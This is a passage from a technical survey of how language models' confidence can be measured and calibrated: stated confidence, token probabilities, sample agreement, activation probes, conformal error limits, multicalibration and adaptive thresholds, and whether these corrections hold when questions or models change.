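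A model's token probabilities also contain more information about its confidence than the number it writes. Averaging over all the numbers the model might have written helps without RLVR as well as after it. Fan and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC of the original Qwen3-8B from 0.644 to 0.765 on mathematics and from 0.690 to 0.782 on programming. However, averaging requires access to token probabilities, and the main practical advantage of stated confidence is that it doesn't.

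### Classifiers on internal activations

An activation classifier, or probe, uses a model's hidden states (activations) to predict whether the model's answer will be right. To train one, a developer records the activations on at least a few hundred questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits a simple model such as logistic regression. The probe can run before the model writes anything, so the system can abstain without generating an answer.

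Kadavath and colleagues built a related predictor by adding an output to a language model and fine-tuning the whole network. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the output to predict how many would be right. On new trivia questions, a 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.864 for separating questions it usually answered correctly from the rest.

Such a predictor might only learn which questions are hard for all models. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability but with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so the predictor had learned at least a little about that model's own knowledge.

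A model's activations can help predict whether its answer is correct even when its stated confidence does not. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes of the activations had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. It cites a possible explanation from Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that models represent their likelihood of being right and the confidence they will state along perpendicular directions in their activations. One could then change without the other.

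### Two studies that seem to disagree

Tian and colleagues reported the best-known result in favour of stated confidence. They concluded that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, and often halved the ECE. But they estimated those probabilities from sample agreement, by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share of the most common one. They did not measure token probabilities, which many of these models did not expose.

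The table gives their results on 1,000 SciQ questions, with stated confidence from the four-guess prompt. The last two columns give the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which measures how well confidence selects correct answers. Higher is better.

| Model | ECE, agreement | ECE, stated | Selection, agreement | Selection, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
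| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

Stated confidence had a much lower ECE for every model, but it was better for selecting answers only with GPT-3.5, and only slightly. The selection scores also depend on accuracy, and the two methods can return different answers, so these scores do not measure ranking alone.

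Rescaling can increase the advantage of stated confidence over agreement among samples. Fitting a temperature reduced GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ from 0.256 to 0.180 for agreement, and from 0.234 to 0.084 for stated confidence with a single guess. When all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is 100%, which no temperature can lower.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose a letter and rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter. The abstract reports AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87 for letter probabilities and 0.52 to 0.68 for stated confidence, though the detailed results for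 individual models differ slightly from these ranges.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The two studies' findings are compatible. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with sample agreement on short written answers and relied mainly on calibration results. Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with the probability of a single letter, using ranking results as their main evidence.

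Stated confidence can be well calibrated even when it is poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. In the medical study, models nearly always stated a confidence above 80, in multiples of five. GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, so such numbers are close to calibrated for it even if they hardly vary. Its Brier score was 0.10 with stated confidence and 0.09 with letter probabilities, a small difference given the large gap in AUROC. For some of the larger models, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than letter probabilities.

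The ranking matters more for deciding which answers a doctor should check. When GPT-4o's letter probability was above the best threshold, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it. With stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. The threshold for letter probabilities rounds to 100%, so a hospital would need to store these probabilities to several decimal places.

The medical results apply to single-letter answers given without reasoning. When Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of the whole response instead, Llama 3.1 70B's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77. The response followed a fixed template and included the confidence rating, so most of its tokens presumably had little to do with medicine.

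The best signal can also depend on the measure used, even within one experiment. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Sample agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for self-evaluation. But stated confidence had the best area under the risk-coverage curve, at 0.30 compared with 0.44 for agreement (lower is better). With so few questions, none of these differences is reliable. On 50 AIME problems, the model gave a readable confidence only three times.

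### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Sampling detects mistakes when the model's answers vary. If a model has learned a wrong date, it may give that date every time, and both agreement and semantic entropy will then indicate complete certainty. Tian and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fit this explanation. Sample agreement was worse than stated confidence for selecting answers in four of the five models. GPT-4's selection score was 0.462 with agreement and 0.619 with stated confidence.

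Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, examined this failure in four models with three to eight billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions made open-ended). They computed semantic entropy from ten samples and trained a probe on 70% of the questions to predict whether the model would be right. They also combined the two into a third score. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA.

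| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Many of Qwen's answers had an entropy of zero, and some of them were wrong. The probe gave these answers a range of scores, often marking the wrong ones as riskier.

A threshold cannot separate answers with the same score, so a large group of ties at the top of the ranking limits how low the selective risk can go. Phillips and colleagues saw this with Ministral on BioASQ, where entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage.

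An AUROC above 0.8 can therefore mislead someone who needs a low error rate. Phillips and colleagues also chose thresholds for error limits between 5% and 30% on one set of questions and measured the actual error rates on another. With semantic entropy, the average gap between the limit and the actual error rate was 8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 11 on BioASQ and 41 on MedicalQA. The MedicalQA gap is so large partly because the models got only about a fifth of those questions right, and partly because a system that declined every question counted as having its full error rate.

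Phillips and colleagues' detailed results only partly support their recommendation to combine entropy with a probe. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in five of the twelve combinations of model and question set and lowered it in seven. The largest drop was on MedicalQA with Ministral, from 0.772 to 0.628. Adding the probe to the average token probability, a weaker signal that takes much less compute, raised the AUROC in ten of the twelve combinations.

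Each test used only 150 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. The argument about ties doesn't depend on those differences, because if right and wrong answers all have zero entropy, only a different signal can separate them. Combining signals will help where the new one is good enough, which a developer needs labelled questions to check.

Probes need access to the model's activations and separate training for each model. Larger models might also make fewer or different consistent errors than the small models in these tests.

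### Which providers expose token probabilities

Users of the leading closed models have fewer signals to choose from. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless a model's reasoning setting is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so their logprobs are unavailable. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but choosing it turns off the reasoning that makes them better at hard questions.

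In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who has lost access to logprobs asks for another way to score confidence. Someone replies that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered them, going back to the first, o1-preview.

Google's Gemini 3 models also no longer return logprobs, and this is intentional, according to a reply on Google's developer forum in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. J_Kvt had asked there why logprobs worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but had since stopped working. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user reports that logprob requests to two Gemini 3 models had worked until the day of the post. Neither thread covers Gemini 4.

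Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets developers use Claude through software written for OpenAI's models. The service ignores requests for logprobs. The page doesn't describe Anthropic's main interface, but Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave Claude out of their study in 2024 because it did not provide logprobs.

Losing access to the final answer's probability matters less for reasoning models, because the chain of thought usually settles the answer before the model writes it. Users also lose the probabilities behind self-evaluation and stated confidence, which could have been more informative. They can estimate the self-evaluation probability by asking the model "Is this answer correct?" many times, but when Tian and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, the estimates were less well calibrated than sample agreement on all three question sets, and worse for selecting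 answers.

That leaves stated confidence and repeated sampling. Sampling is expensive with reasoning models because each sample requires a new chain of thought. Anthropic's compatibility service also returns only one answer per request, so a user has to send the question again for each sample. A developer who needs a cheap score can train a smaller model to predict from a closed model's text whether the answer is right. Developers who use open models can compute all six signals and compare them on their own questions.

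## Do corrections and error limits hold on new questions?

Whichever signal developers choose, they set the temperature or threshold using questions whose answers people have already marked. The corrections and guarantees hold for users' new questions only if those questions come from the same source as the marked ones.

Stated precisely, this assumption is exchangeability, the condition from conformal risk control that every order of the questions is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from one fixed source always meet it. Wang and colleagues, whose method starts from a safe threshold and lowers it, apply the assumption to pairs of a confidence score and a record of whether the answer was wrong. The topic itself therefore doesn't matter, and a threshold set on chemistry questions would work on history questions if confidence and errors followed the same pattern there.

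The assumption can fail in three ways:

- **A new subject.** Answers with 90% confidence may be right 90% of the time in chemistry and 60% of the time in history.
- **A changed mix.** The model is as reliable as before on each kind of question, but users ask more of the hard ones.
- **An updated model.** The questions stay the same, but the new version gives them different confidences.

A change in the mix of questions can push the error rate above an overall limit, because that limit can hide large differences between groups. Suppose three quarters of the accepted answers are about general knowledge and 4% of those are wrong, while the other quarter are about law and 28% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 28% = 10%, which meets a 10% limit. If legal answers later make up half of the accepted answers, the overall rate rises to 16%.

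### A harder mix of questions

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a change in the mix of question difficulty in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They sorted 1,172 science questions from ARC-Challenge into easy, medium and hard by the model's own confidence. In each of 500 trials, they set a threshold for accepting answers on equal numbers of each, using the exact binomial bound with a 10% error limit and δ = 0.05, then tested it on a mix of 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard questions. The table gives the share of trials in which the overall error rate among accepted answers exceeded 10%.

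| Model | One threshold, same mix | One threshold, harder mix | Threshold for each group, harder mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 11% |

The rates in the first column already exceed the 5% that δ allows. One likely reason is that the procedure picks the loosest passing threshold out of 100 and doesn't apply Kotte's rule of stopping at the first failure.

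The 47% failure rate is less serious than it sounds, because Qwen's average error rate rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, right at the limit, and ordinary variation then pushed nearly half of the trials over it. Salem and colleagues also sorted the questions by the model's own confidence, so adding hard questions meant adding low-confidence ones. When they sorted by another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31–39% of trials.

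Individual groups did much worse than the overall figure. With a single threshold, the worst group exceeded 10% in 70–96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix.

A separate threshold for each group solves most of the problem, because a limit that holds within every group also holds for any mix of them. But if three guarantees can each fail 5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails can be up to 15%. Salem and colleagues' full method therefore divides δ by the number of groups. It also arranges the groups in a tree, so a question that fails its own group's threshold can still pass the threshold of the larger group around it. Small groups need this fallback because they may have too few accepted answers to certify a limit, even with no errors. To certify a 10% limit, a group needs at least 29 accepted answers without an error if δ is 0.05, and 44 if that δ is split among five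 groups.

When the mix of questions stayed the same, the full method lowered coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. Their error rates fell to about 2%, far below the limit, so they could have given many of the withheld answers without exceeding it.

Most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened a single threshold until the model answered only as many questions as it did with the full group method, the threshold protected the groups about as well in five of six comparisons. But a developer wouldn't know in advance how strict to make that threshold, whereas the group method finds a safe level automatically.

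### When confidence works worse for one group

Confidence can also separate right answers from wrong ones better in some groups than in others. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 16 African languages. The AUROC of the token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, even with a confidence threshold chosen in hindsight.

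Fitting Platt scaling separately for each language reduced the calibration error but left the 7.6% unchanged, because Platt scaling preserves the order of the answers within each language. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from language rather than difficulty. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, ranking the English answers by confidence worked almost as badly.

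According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), models like Llama 3 are calibrated only in English. A test set of mostly English questions could therefore miss miscalibration in other languages.

### Multicalibration

Overall calibration can hide differences between groups too. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about academic citations. Suppose it gives 80% confidence to 100 answers of each kind, and gets 95 capitals and 65 citations right. It looks perfectly calibrated overall because 160 of its 200 answers, or 80%, are right.

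Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, asks for calibration within every group on a list:

P(answer correct, given confidence p and group g) = p

The groups can overlap, since a question can be both about mathematics and at high-school level. Correcting one group can therefore disturb another, and the basic algorithm works in rounds:

1. For every group and confidence level, compute the gap between confidence and accuracy.
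2. Find the largest squared gap, weighted by the share of answers it affects.
3. Shift those confidences to the observed accuracy.
4. Repeat until no large gap remains.

Apart from small rounding effects, each round lowers the Brier score on the calibration data, so the process has to end. In the example, the process moves the capitals to 95% and the citations to 65%, and the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.1375. The capitals now rank above the citations, which a single temperature could not achieve.

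To form groups, Detommaso and colleagues clustered similar prompts or had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They tested four open models from 2022 and 2023 on MMLU. On 12 of 16 topics, the basic multicalibration algorithm did worse than a single Platt-style correction applied to all questions, because it fitted noise in small groups. An improved version corrects larger sets of answers at a time and stops when the error on separate data no longer falls. It beat the single correction on every topic, but usually by a small margin. For law, the average squared gap was 0.126 before correction, 0.0096 with the single correction and 0.0085 with the improved version. For security, the figures were 0.149, 0.038 and 0.024.

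The benefit of calibrating by group depends on how well the groups separate good answers from bad ones, and topics may not be the best choice. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at computer-security answers to which a predictor calibrated by topic had given 70–80% confidence. About 75% of the answers were right, in line with that confidence. But only 50% were right when the model's chain of thought had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest. Adding groups based on the chain of thought lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15% on four question sets.

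Multicalibration still works when new questions come from the listed groups in different proportions, because it calibrates confidences within each group. It can't correct for subjects missing from the calibration data. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that the guarantee does not cover prompts written to defeat it.

### New subjects and updated models

In an earlier example, a model's answers with 98% confidence were right 83% of the time, and a temperature of 2.45 corrected the confidence to match. Suppose the model is just as confident in a new subject but is right only 70% of the time. The old temperature would still lower its confidence to 83%, while lowering it to 70% would take a temperature of 4.6. He et al. saw such differences between tasks when they tried one temperature for all of them.

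*Thermometer* (2024) learns from many tasks to predict a temperature for a task without labelled answers. It reports that its predictions carry over to other benchmarks and to models of other sizes in the same family. The predictions also improved as the number of training tasks grew.

*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a more flexible learned correction on one question set and tests it on another. The correction transferred fairly well between TriviaQA and SciQ, but less well to or from PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things. On average, the transferred corrections still lowered ECE by about 14 percentage points, but they hardly changed the ranking.

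A threshold can be too strict when the new questions are easier than those used to set it, and too loose when they are harder. When Salem and colleagues set a threshold on MMLU-Pro and used it on ARC-Challenge, an easier test, Llama answered only 29% of the questions, and Qwen and Gemma answered none. A threshold set on easy questions gave Qwen an error rate of 23% on hard ones. With a threshold set on 500 marked ARC questions, Llama could answer 70% of the questions, but adding the MMLU-Pro questions to those 500 reduced this to 42%.

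Changing the prompt can have much the same effect as changing the model, because it changes the confidences on the same questions. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step, the error rate at the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold reduced it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Wording the prompt more formally made almost no difference.

Salem and colleagues also compressed the models' parameters to 4 bits, a common way to reduce the resources needed to run them. Gemma's accuracy fell only from 77.7% to 74.1%, but its coverage fell from 29% to 6%. They set a new threshold after each compression, so the experiment doesn't show how well the old threshold would have worked. But a model's confidences can evidently change even when its accuracy falls only slightly.

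### Thresholds that adapt

Kotte tested thresholds on data that differed more from the data used to set them. He set thresholds for finding names in news text and used them on social media posts and Wikipedia, and he set thresholds on trivia and used them on questions typed into a search engine. Across several models, this made 16 transfers. The fixed thresholds failed to keep errors within a 10% limit on 14 of them, and on the other two the system answered almost nothing. Without abstaining, the models would have had error rates of 40–84% on the new data. Even with a perfect ranking of their answers, they would have had to withhold at least a third of them to meet the limit.

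Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, keeps adjusting to new data. For abstention, the rule after each question should be

new threshold = old threshold + γ(e − α)

where e is 1 if the system gave a wrong answer and 0 if it was right or abstained, and γ sets the size of the steps. With γ = 0.01 and a 10% limit, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009, and anything else lowers it by 0.001. The threshold therefore holds steady when one question in ten gets a wrong answer.

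Adding up the changes over T questions gives

average of e = α + (last threshold − first threshold) / (γT)

If confidences lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't rise much above 1. After 10,000 questions, wrong answers can therefore make up at most about 11% of all questions, no matter how the questions change. As in conformal abstention, the limit applies to errors as a share of all questions, not just those answered.

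Kotte tried seven values of γ, from 0.001 to 0.1. With every value, the adaptive method exceeded the limit on 14 of the 16 transfers. However, his paper prints the rule with the opposite sign, which lowers the threshold after an error. In one run, the system answered 99% of the questions with an error rate of 53%. A rule that became stricter after each error would have stopped most answers within a few hundred questions. The experiments may therefore have used the printed sign, in which case they provide little evidence about the method.

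The adaptive method did better when the change was gradual. With the data in their original order, such as news articles by date, fixed thresholds exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 settings, while adaptive thresholds exceeded it in only 1. Kotte also made error-prone examples up to three times as common. Fixed thresholds then failed in up to 56% of settings, and adaptive ones in fewer than 12%. The doubt about the sign also applies to these results.

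Even with the right sign, the method needs feedback after each answer on whether it was correct. Kotte proves that feedback on only the questions the system answered is not enough for a strict guarantee. The system gets no feedback on a new subject until it answers a question about it, and that first answer may be wrong, so only a system that never answers is certain to stay within the limit.

Full feedback also shows whether the answers a system withheld were right, so the system can test itself on a new subject without exposing users to errors. Kotte's monitor uses this feedback to keep an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold, and it answers only when a bound is within the limit. It stayed within the limit on all 16 transfers only because it answered almost nothing, so it certified no useful threshold for any of them. One model could answer 56% of the social media posts within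 a 40% error limit.

Some applications provide full feedback without extra work. In forecasting, every forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, even if the system didn't publish it. But a doctor would have to grade the answers a medical assistant withheld, which would defeat much of the assistant's purpose.

### Monitoring and refitting

Defenders of these methods reply that no one should expect a single fit to last. Statisticians routinely monitor their models and refit them when the data change. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) refits its temperatures for every model and dataset, and presents this as a light form of the adaptation developers already do when they move a model to a new field.

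Refitting can work with only a few hundred marked questions. When Salem and colleagues moved to ARC-Challenge, Llama could answer 56% of the test after refitting on 100 marked questions, 68% with 250 and 70% with 500.

Salem and colleagues also argue that it is better for a system to fail noticeably, by abstaining too often, than to fail unnoticed. When they reversed 10% of the calibration labels at random, Qwen's coverage fell from 85% to 9%, but its error rate never exceeded the limit. Anyone running the system would notice such a drop without having to mark any answers.

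Other failures are harder to notice. After the prompt changed, Qwen still answered two thirds of the questions, and a developer could have discovered that a fifth of its answers were wrong only by marking them. For each regular check to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 16%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer would have to mark about 180 randomly chosen accepted answers. Checking each group separately would multiply that work.

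The best argument for corrections and error limits is that people who rely on a model's raw confidences face the same changes in subject, question mix and model, but have never measured an error rate that could show them when results got worse.
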